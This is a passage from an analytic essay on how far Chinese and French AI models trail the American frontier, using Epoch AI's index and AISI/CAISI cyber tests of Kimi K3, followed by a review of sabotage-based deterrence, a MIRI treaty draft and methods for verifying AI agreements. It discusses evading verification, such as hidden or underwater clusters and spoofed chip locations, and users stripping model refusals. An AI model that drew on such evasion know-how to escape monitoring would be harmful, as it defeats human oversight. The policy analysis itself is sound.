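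We can convert a gap in points to months by finding when the frontier had the same score. A follower's score nearly always falls between those of two frontier models, so the result is a range. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, the last frontier model that scored below K3 is GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2 and came out on 5 February 2026. The first that scored above it is GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6 and came out on 5 March. K3 came out 161 days after GPT-5.3 Codex and 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, so it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

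R1's score falls between those of OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6 points, 12 September 2024) and o1 (142.7 points, 17 December 2024), so it was 1.1 to 4.3 months behind. The table repeats the calculation for three other models that set Chinese records when they came out. The last column uses both ends of the 90% interval around each Chinese model's score.

| Chinese model | Release date | ECI | Months behind | Months behind, allowing for error |
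|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1–4.3 | 1.1–4.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.3–3.8 | 0–10.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7–7.6 | 5.7–9.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2–6.0 | 3.4–7.4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4–5.3 | 2.8–7.9 |

R1's estimated lag is the same across its whole error interval, because that interval fits inside a six-point gap between two OpenAI models. Qwen3 Thinking, given its error bars, could have been anywhere from level with the frontier to ten months behind. Even the last column understates the uncertainty, since the American scores have error bars too.

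The measured gap also depends on the starting date. Epoch AI's published minimum of four months makes sense only if it counts from the release of the last American model that the Chinese model had matched. Counting from the American model that was still ahead would put R1 only about one month behind. By the first method, R1 was 4.3 months behind and K3 was 5.3 months behind, so K3 didn't set a record for the smallest gap.

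Release days also make the trailing country look closer than it usually is. The day before K3 came out, China's best model, Qwen3.7-Max, was 7.1 to 7.9 months behind. K3 cut the lag to 4.4 to 5.3 months. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten K3, and the lag had grown back to between 5.9 and 6.8 months. Headlines appear when the gap is smallest, whereas the seven-month average also includes the days between releases.

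Epoch AI similarly measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones between January and May 2026, and its results suggest a lag of four to eight and a half months, depending on the method. This is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, which gave an average lag of four months. The lag is six months if the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's. The average gap in scores was 8 points, which takes about seven months to close at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Epoch AI also compared those 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months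 apart.

Epoch AI thinks its four-month figure may be too low, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public tests. American companies also don't always release their best models, so the estimate has no scores for the unreleased ones.

All the scores change as new results arrive. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 in the data for the open-weight study to 161.7 in September, a difference equal to about two months of progress. Nearly all of these calculations for 2026 are consistent with China being three to eight months behind, but the index isn't precise enough to support an exact figure such as five months.

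### DeepSeek-R1

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first models of this kind in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, built R1 by further training V3, a general model it had released on 26 December 2024. V3 scored 133.1, so the reasoning training added 6.6 points.

The roughly $5.6 million often quoted as the cost of R1 covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek reported that this training took 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and the figure assumes a price of $2 an hour. The reported chip-hours are believable. Epoch AI estimates that V3's training took about 3.4×10^24 operations, which implies 3.4×10^14 operations per second for each chip, a normal rate for this hardware. But the $5.6 million leaves out salaries, earlier experiments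 and the purchase of the chips, so it is far below the cost of developing R1.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4×10^24 operations in total, less than half the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. About 1,200 H100 chips could do that many in 100 days. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, came out five weeks later. It took about 95 times as much compute and scored slightly lower, at 137.6, though the error ranges overlap. So on this index, one change of method had roughly the same effect as a hundredfold increase in compute. Yudkowsky and Sandberg had this kind of jump in mind when they worried about software. However, one of the largest developers in the United States made the jump first.

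DeepSeek's progress was clearly visible before R1. The company had opened a preview of its reasoning model to the public in November 2024, and V3 was only 3.4 to 6.2 months behind the frontier. Still, R1 was better than China's earlier models suggested it would be. Extending a straight line from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024 through V3 in December gives a score of 134.2 at R1's release date, 5.5 points below R1's actual score. A forecaster could have expected R1 only by noticing that OpenAI's new method worked and assuming that a good Chinese team could reproduce it within months.

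DeepSeek released R1 and its weights on Monday, 20 January 2025, but American share prices barely moved for a week. On 27 January, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, almost $600 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that good models would need fewer Nvidia chips. President Trump called the release "a wake-up call" for American industry the same day. Anyone could have downloaded the model a week before the fall, so investors' surprise is weak evidence that the work was secret or unforeseeable.

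The US government later tested DeepSeek's models itself, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also found that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. That rise may matter more for the spread of AI than small differences in benchmark scores.

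### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, built a far larger model, K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to the *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The company called it the first open model of its size. K3 splits most of its parameters among 896 "experts", or sub-networks, and uses only 16 of these at a time, which lowers the cost of running it. Moonshot estimated that its new design and training methods had made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as for Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. Ho and colleagues had estimated a similar yearly gain, 2.8-fold, for language models in general, so K3 doesn't seem to depend on an extraordinary discovery.

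According to the announcement, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work late in the project on optimising kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run a model efficiently. This is relevant to the intelligence explosion because, if AI that improves AI gives its owners an advantage, followers get some of that advantage too.

Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It promised to publish the model's weights by 27 July, eleven days after the launch.

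K3 should have surprised people less than R1 did. After testing Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI said Moonshot had developed China's most capable model, though it found only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. It also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the domestic frontier. A straight line through the scores of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and Qwen3.7-Max in May reaches 156.3 points on 16 July. K3 scored 157.3, and the difference is well within the margin of error. This test is easy to pass in hindsight, because one can choose which two models to draw the line through. Still, someone extending that line could have roughly predicted how capable China's best model would be that summer, though not whether it would come from Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

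*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) nevertheless described a "brewing anxiety" in Washington about Chinese open models. This time officials responded quickly. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested K3's hacking ability and published their results on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the weights were due to be released.

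### Far behind in score, a few months behind in time

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests whose results looked reassuring for the United States. In one, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for cyberattacks in June, and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code it chose, while the American models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases.

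The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven of ten for the best American models. The network had no active defenders, and the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

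A gap of 32% to 76% could reflect a lag of months rather than years. If K3 was five months behind, it matched the American frontier of February 2026. In April, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in its records when it tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. K3 would therefore look very weak beside the models of July, even if the lag in time had not changed.

Earlier work by the British institute supports this interpretation. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. For most of 2025, open models had lagged by 6 to 10 months. AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and it warned that future open models might not repeat April's jumps.

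The Chinese company Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with more late-stage training, so Moonshot apparently didn't repeat the long and expensive first stage. In December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, an American model released in June, on three new and better-defended networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. However, neither model completed the hardest of AISI's networks, and Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the skills available to everyone had increased.

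A July report that K3 was far behind is compatible with a December report that its successor had caught up with the American frontier as of June, because the lag was around four or five months both times. A government that took the July scores as a sign of safety would have had until early November to act on them.

General comparisons of K3.1 Pro are less consistent. Franzen reported that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index. Both reports can be true only if the closed models improved a great deal in those six weeks or if GPT-6 Astra was well below the best closed models.

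DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, is a useful check on all these methods because several groups measured it. CAISI estimated, using its own benchmarks, that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The ECI range is 8.5 to 10.4 months. AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks, but on the simulated network it did worse than an American model released seven months earlier, which had not even been at the cyber frontier. A country could therefore be close to the frontier on one dangerous ability and far behind on another.

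### France and everyone else

China's progress doesn't show that every country could do the same. France is the best test, because it has the strongest AI developer outside the United States and China, Mistral AI. Its Mistral Medium 3.5, released on 28 April 2026, scored 142.5, almost exactly the same as o1 from December 2024. That put it about 16 months behind the United States (12 to 20 months, allowing for error in its score). It was nine months behind China, where Alibaba had passed that score in July 2025.

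France used to be much closer, which suggests that a country can go from near the frontier to far behind it within two years. Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, scored 127.5, which put it only 3.5 to 4.8 months behind the frontier and ahead of every Chinese model at the time. Scores from 2024 have very wide error bars, but the change since then is much too large for them to explain. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 took about 2.1×10^25 operations to train, as much as GPT-4 and five times as much as R1.

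Other countries have fallen further behind. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B, which scored 111.7 on Epoch AI's index when GPT-4 had 126.2. The institute's latest model in the September 2026 data is a small one from May 2024. Every 2026 model in that data comes from a developer in the United States, China or France. The index leaves out models without enough published test results, so an untested national project would not appear.

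Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. Epoch AI's table for the comparison with China lists the developer's models as both American and British, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which each led the index on release. Its later table for open-weight models lists the developer as only American. Whether every frontier model is American therefore depends partly on whether models are classified by who owns the developer or by where its researchers work, though an inspector would care more about where the chips are.

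Spreading training over many countries hasn't produced a competitor either. In November 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect and its partners finished INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on chips in several countries. It scored 100.2, the same as an ordinary American model from June 2023 and 36 points below o1-mini. INTELLECT-1 was small, with ten billion parameters, and was more a demonstration than an attempt at the frontier, but it was still far less capable than a hidden rival would need to be.

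### How followers catch up

A follower can avoid much of what a leader spends finding out which ideas work. The cheapest way to do this is distillation, in which the follower trains its own model on answers collected from a stronger one. If those answers include the reasoning behind them, the follower's model learns from working solutions instead of having to discover them by trial and error.

On the day it released R1, DeepSeek also published smaller models made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's outputs, which showed how easily one model can gain abilities from another. With Llama, an American open-weight model learned to reason from a Chinese one, so capabilities can spread between the two countries in either direction.

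It is less clear how much Chinese developers have learned in this way from closed American models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing it, but didn't publish the evidence. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible explanation for K3's poor results in hacking. This makes some sense, because if the public versions of American models refuse to write attacks, a model trained on their output has none to copy and would be weakest in the areas the safeguards cover. But the April jumps explain the same results without distillation. K3.1 Pro also closed most of the gap within three months, so if distillation did leave K3 with this weakness, Moonshot found another way to fix it.

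Theft would close the gap completely, though only for a while. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of K3 is a file of 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in under 40 minutes. The thief would get the full model, including abilities that the developer's safeguards hide from ordinary users. But the thief wouldn't get the team, training data or chips that would produce the next version, and so would immediately start to fall behind again, unless the stolen model could be used to speed up the thief's own research.

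A thief would also have reason to keep a stolen model secret. A model running in a hidden data centre would not appear in the ECI, so the real lag could be shorter than the measured one. The lag could instead be longer, because American companies keep some models to themselves. For example, OpenAI announced o3 a month before R1 came out but did not release it until April 2025. R1 was 3 points behind the best model then available to the public and 7 points behind o3.

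When a developer publishes its weights, everyone else catches up with it at once. AISI points out that the developer can then no longer monitor users or improve the safeguards, and that users can often remove the model's learned refusals. Running a very large model still takes a lot of hardware. K3 would need about 35 H100 chips just to hold its parameters at one byte each. At the Colossus cluster's price per chip, those would cost around $1.2 million. That is too much for most hobbyists, but a government ministry, a university or a well-funded criminal group in practically every country could afford it. Using someone else's copy can be very cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with the American models it resembled.

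The hacking capability appeared in an American company's closed model in June 2026, in a Chinese company's model in October, and in a downloadable model in November, a spread of about five months. Almost any country could already run a system as capable as a recent frontier model, which is different from being able to build one.

### Following quickly and getting there first

R1 and K3 don't show that the next breakthrough is just as likely to come from China. When DeepSeek began to train R1, it knew that long reasoning could be made to work, because OpenAI had sold a product that did it. Even without technical details, that knowledge helps a team choose which of many uncertain ideas to use its chips on. A team that copies a solution in four months might have needed four years to find it, or might never have looked for it.

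The people who were shocked by R1 had mostly overestimated the lag between the American frontier and other countries. That mistake is serious for anyone counting on a long head start, because they have half the time they expected to fix vulnerable software or negotiate with a rival. But it doesn't mean they were watching the wrong country. Through the end of August 2026, a government that watched only the leading American developers would have seen every frontier score on the ECI before it appeared anywhere else.

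That record still doesn't rule out a Chinese lead. In September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the best Chinese model scored 129.1 points. The best American model without reasoning training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130. Reasoning training later added 6.6 points to DeepSeek's V3. If a Chinese company had found the method a few months before OpenAI and gained as much from it, China would have been almost 6 points ahead. The scores from that period are rough, but the gap was small enough that one new training method could have reversed it.

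The same was true in July 2026, when K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5. American companies can run many more large experiments, so they are more likely to find the next such idea, especially if its value only shows at scale. But it would protect their lead only if they kept it secret. A country in Mistral's position, 19 or 20 points behind, would need an idea three times as powerful.

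## Deterrence, treaties and verification against an unexpected breakthrough (2025–2026)

With the American lead so small, neither the United States nor China could safely assume that its own developers would be first. Researchers therefore worked out detailed plans for threatening rival projects, limiting everyone's hardware by treaty, and reaching an agreement quickly after a disaster. The plans differ in how much a government has to know beforehand. A threat works only if someone identifies the dangerous project in time to stop it, while a limit on chips applies to every project, including the ones nobody suspects.

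### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built *Superintelligence Strategy* around a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance. If each side expects this from the other, neither has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

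The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, though, a state disrupts a rival's project before it can succeed, rather than retaliating after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

A state would begin with covert sabotage and, if necessary, move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, to build data centres in rural areas where an attack would kill few civilians, and to avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion",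 in which a large fleet of AI systems does AI research without human help.

Deterrence by sabotage depends on detecting a rival's project in time. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments can do this because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and intelligence agencies would readily spy on them. They also say that most projections put the time from recursive self-improvement to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage.

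David Abecassis disagrees in *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, where Shulman worked). He thinks recursion might finish in days or weeks, and that it is in any case about the latest point at which a rival could react. It may also have no clear beginning. If AI does 40% of a laboratory's research this year, 55% next year and 70% the year after, no single step obviously justifies an attack. Developers often fail to predict what their next model can do, and a foreign government has less information than they do.

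Abecassis also finds the argument circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten sabotage to obtain inspections. But without inspections, a state may not know when to carry out the threat, so the threat isn't very convincing.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are relatively easy to watch, but that a new algorithm, model design or way of learning from less data may matter as much and is harder to see. Work is spread across many companies and sites, and spies who watch a rival's progress can also steal it, which gives the rival another reason for secrecy. Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior American officials. R1's preview was public, which weakens the example, but a government that missed it could certainly miss a secret model.

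They can also see a threat that doesn't exist. Arnold imagines American analysts watching China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it is close to superintelligence. Suppose a government believes that an attack would work, and that losing the race would be twenty times as bad as the conflict the attack would start. It then does better by attacking whenever it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that its rival is about to succeed. At that threshold, nineteen attacks in twenty would hit a project that was not about to succeed. The false alarms before the detection of the 1949 Soviet test did no harm, because nobody planned to respond with an attack.

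Rendall and colleagues add that a secret cyberattack might cripple one side's forces without that side knowing, so that both sides enter a war expecting to win. They also see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, threats of sabotage could push China into a race it hasn't joined.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but they blame superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that rivals would be tempted to attack even without MAIM, which at least gives them warnings, smaller steps and a reason to accept inspection. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact red line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. This comparison seems to miss the main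 difficulty, which is that a laboratory might automate its research without any outward sign, whereas everyone knows within minutes when a power grid fails.

#### Whether sabotage would stop a project

A developer can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to Abecassis. He has also taken part in simulation exercises in which American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed progress but never halted it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They warn that if projects became hard to sabotage by computer, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

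In another objection, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state that gives up its programme loses roughly as much as it would if a rival wrecked it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one, because a state that presses on has to spend money on defences and reveals its intentions to others by its behaviour.

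In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Oscar Delaney and Peter Wildeford doubt that either superpower could gain a decisive advantage when their AI systems are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country whose AI began improving itself could turn those months into an overwhelming lead. This may be true, but it makes deterrence harder, because the more abruptly a small lead can grow, the less time a rival has to notice it and respond.

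MAIM suits a breakthrough that happens over several months at a large site in a known country. It is much less useful if the location is unknown, because a government can't threaten a project it hasn't identified. It also deters only deliberate choices. A company that crosses a dangerous threshold unexpectedly has not weighed the risk of sabotage first, and its own government may not know the threshold has been crossed. Abecassis concludes that the red lines should be set much earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of chips.

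### A treaty that limits everyone's hardware

In November 2025, Abecassis and three colleagues at MIRI turned the idea of earlier red lines into a full treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

The draft doesn't try to predict how much training would be dangerous. It sets limits well below the frontier and treats any unauthorised training above them as an attempt to build superintelligence:

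- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code and data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before training starts.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal, apart from special exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.
- Further training of models that already exist may use at most 10^23.

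These rules would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the upper limit.

Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Governments would register all such clusters within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

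The draft also restricts research, because it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a task that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and sixteen H100s could complete it in about a week with no inspector present. The draft therefore bans work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on more efficient AI chips, and on ways to spread training over sites that escape monitoring. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The draft considers this feasible because the leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff.

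Countries that refused to join could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members, though they could still rent monitored chips. If one of them seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb its hardware. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large clusters and chip factories. The proposal aims to cover nearly every country because it estimates that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, and one by the United States and China perhaps a couple of years.

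This plan works much better than MAIM when the date of a breakthrough is unknown, because its limits apply from the start. It also works when the location is unknown, as long as the breakthrough needs a lot of hardware. The paper acknowledges that a different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and that the agreement would fail if that approach succeeded. The plan would therefore not prevent Yudkowsky's scenario of a breakthrough on a desktop computer.

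A newer problem is that the draft lets people keep running existing models. Its 2025 assessment was that those models could not do much to advance superintelligence. By July 2026, an early version of Kimi K3 was already helping to develop the final version. If existing models can do useful AI research, limits on training do not restrict that part of the process.

#### Enforcement, cost and power

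The MIRI team concedes that governments don't currently want such a treaty. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House. The United States sees no reason to bind its AI industry internationally when it can regulate at home, and China can't accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights and training processes. The MIRI team argues that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and suggests starting with hotlines, joint declarations and advance notice of large training runs.

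Even with willing governments, the treaty's text would let the United States or China block a short-notice inspection of itself. Inspectors can visit a suspected site at short notice only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously, and at first those two countries are its only members. Both would still use their own intelligence services to investigate, and a refusal would look suspicious, but the treaty is supposed to relieve such suspicion.

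Members would also keep their chips, so a government that broke the agreement could move fast. The authors estimate that destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen that delay to a decade or more, but they chose to keep existing AI services running and rely on monitoring instead.

The downsides would be large. The authors list lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information and damage to industry and financial markets. They consider these worth accepting to avoid even a 10% chance of human extinction. That argument won't persuade someone who puts the chance at 0.1%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything, so most gave a lower figure.

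Critics might also fear a system that tracks researchers and centralises computing. The authors respond that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. But their treaty would also concentrate power. The Executive Council can amend it for every member by consensus within the council, and it reviews attacks on other countries only after they have begun. A government outside the council would have to trust Washington and Beijing not to make agreements at its expense.

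### What inspectors could detect

Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* how one government could check another's claims about AI if that government was trying hard to cheat. They think verification is probably feasible even at short notice, but only if governments accept intrusive inspections, because most of the technology that could replace inspectors needs years of development. Aaron Scher later co-wrote the MIRI treaty.

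Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre and install cameras to show that none are removed. New chips could also report their location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. However, a chip proves its identity with a secret key, and someone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

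Checking what the chips are doing is harder. An operator could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for an illegal training run. They could also rerun a random sample of jobs. If 5% of the records are false, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the reruns need a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which would be difficult to arrange. Measuring electricity use is less intrusive, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would expose a government disguising its work.

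They are more hopeful about limiting connection speeds. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with the outside. Answering users' questions needs little outside traffic, while a large training run needs many groups to exchange huge updates. Over a one-gigabit-per-second link, the two-trillion-byte update in the earlier example would take almost four and a half hours. Even if a violator shared results only every 500 steps, training would take about four times as long as without the limit. A patient government might accept that delay, so the permitted speed would have to fall as training methods improved.

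Another option is to place a tamper-resistant processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Governments may also want to test one another's models. Secure hardware could show that the model under test is the one in use, without revealing its weights. This would catch a substituted model, but an ability that nobody thought to test for could still come as a surprise.

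#### How large a data centre could stay hidden

The methods for declared chips don't help with undeclared sites. A larger site can train a model faster but is easier to find. The MIRI treaty includes estimates for sites of several sizes, and the table extends its calculation to a training run of 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest in 2025.

| Size of cluster (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Chance of finding it |
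|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Possibly quite difficult |

The times assume the chips run very efficiently, about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier example of a 29,000-chip training run.

Clusters that are hard to find are too small for frontier training today, but this may change. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the times in the third column will shrink to those in the second in a little over four years. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could then train a model that matches a leading 2025 model in 12 days.

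Satellites can spot the power lines and cooling equipment of a large site. The MIRI team suggests sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter, since smelters use similar amounts of power and could hide a data centre. A site that a government hides from the beginning is harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that nobody can completely rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100 equivalents, though concealing one would be difficult. It traces an estimated 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to an owner, and investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest.

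A million H100s would need about 1.5 gigawatts and would be hard to hide in one place. Ten sites of 100,000 would be easier to hide, and one of them would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations. Some might be under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) judges that an underwater site of that size is technically feasible in demanding conditions. The best time to detect it would be during construction, because few factories make suitable pressure vessels and ships that lay power cables are easy to track. Once it was running, investigators would have to listen for it with underwater microphones or watch for maintenance.

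Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Tracking also helps against training spread over many small sites. It can't account for chips smuggled before tracking began, including the hundreds of thousands probably already in China.

Secret research leaves even less for inspectors to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to enforce limits on it, including methods for exposing covert projects. But if inspectors have a 90% chance of finding hidden chips and a 30% chance of finding hidden research, a government that wants to cheat will choose to hide research. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the general point that a verification system catches cheating about as often as its weakest part does. The weakest part is probably the detection of research into new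 ideas, and that research is also the most likely source of an unexpected breakthrough.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the extra time that the treaty's supporters want could be dangerous. Her essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of five essays that RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned. She argues that the greatest risk comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, because governments may misjudge one another and attack by mistake. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten that period and give governments a shared idea of what to expect.

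Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, takes the opposite view in the same collection. He thinks speed is already making companies neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves.

They disagree partly about how much haste adds to the danger. Suppose a slow approach takes ten years, with a 5% chance of a disastrous conflict each year. The total risk is about 40%. A two-year race with the same yearly risk has a total risk of about 10%, but if haste raises the yearly risk above roughly 23%, the race is more dangerous. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, and the calculation leaves out risks other than war.

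Kreps's argument requires the race to be open as well as fast, but competitors who think they are close to winning usually become more secretive. Openness is also risky, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model two rivals take fewer precautions when they learn that they are level. Her argument works best for an expected breakthrough that arrives sooner, and does little for an unexpected one, because a faster race doesn't help a government work out where to look.

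James Fearon, another contributor, questions how much a country could gain from a breakthrough. He thinks that even very advanced AI would not allow a safe first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, which could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems off the internet. He also thinks no one could properly test such an attack beforehand. If he is right, a government that discovers a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, a danger that doesn't depend much on which country develops AGI first.

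Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may still attack. He suggests that countries developing AGI could protect their sites, threaten retaliation, or reassure rivals by sharing information and technology. Protecting the sites conflicts with MAIM, which relies on them staying vulnerable. Retaliation is difficult if the victim can't tell who carried out the sabotage.

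Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control can work, because civilian and military AI are often the same and checking one exposes the other. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid losing important markets. Marking military AI could reduce false alarms among members. But a civilian model that unexpectedly proved to be strong AI would carry no military mark, and a breakthrough by a company outside the cartel would not be covered.

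### What middle powers could do

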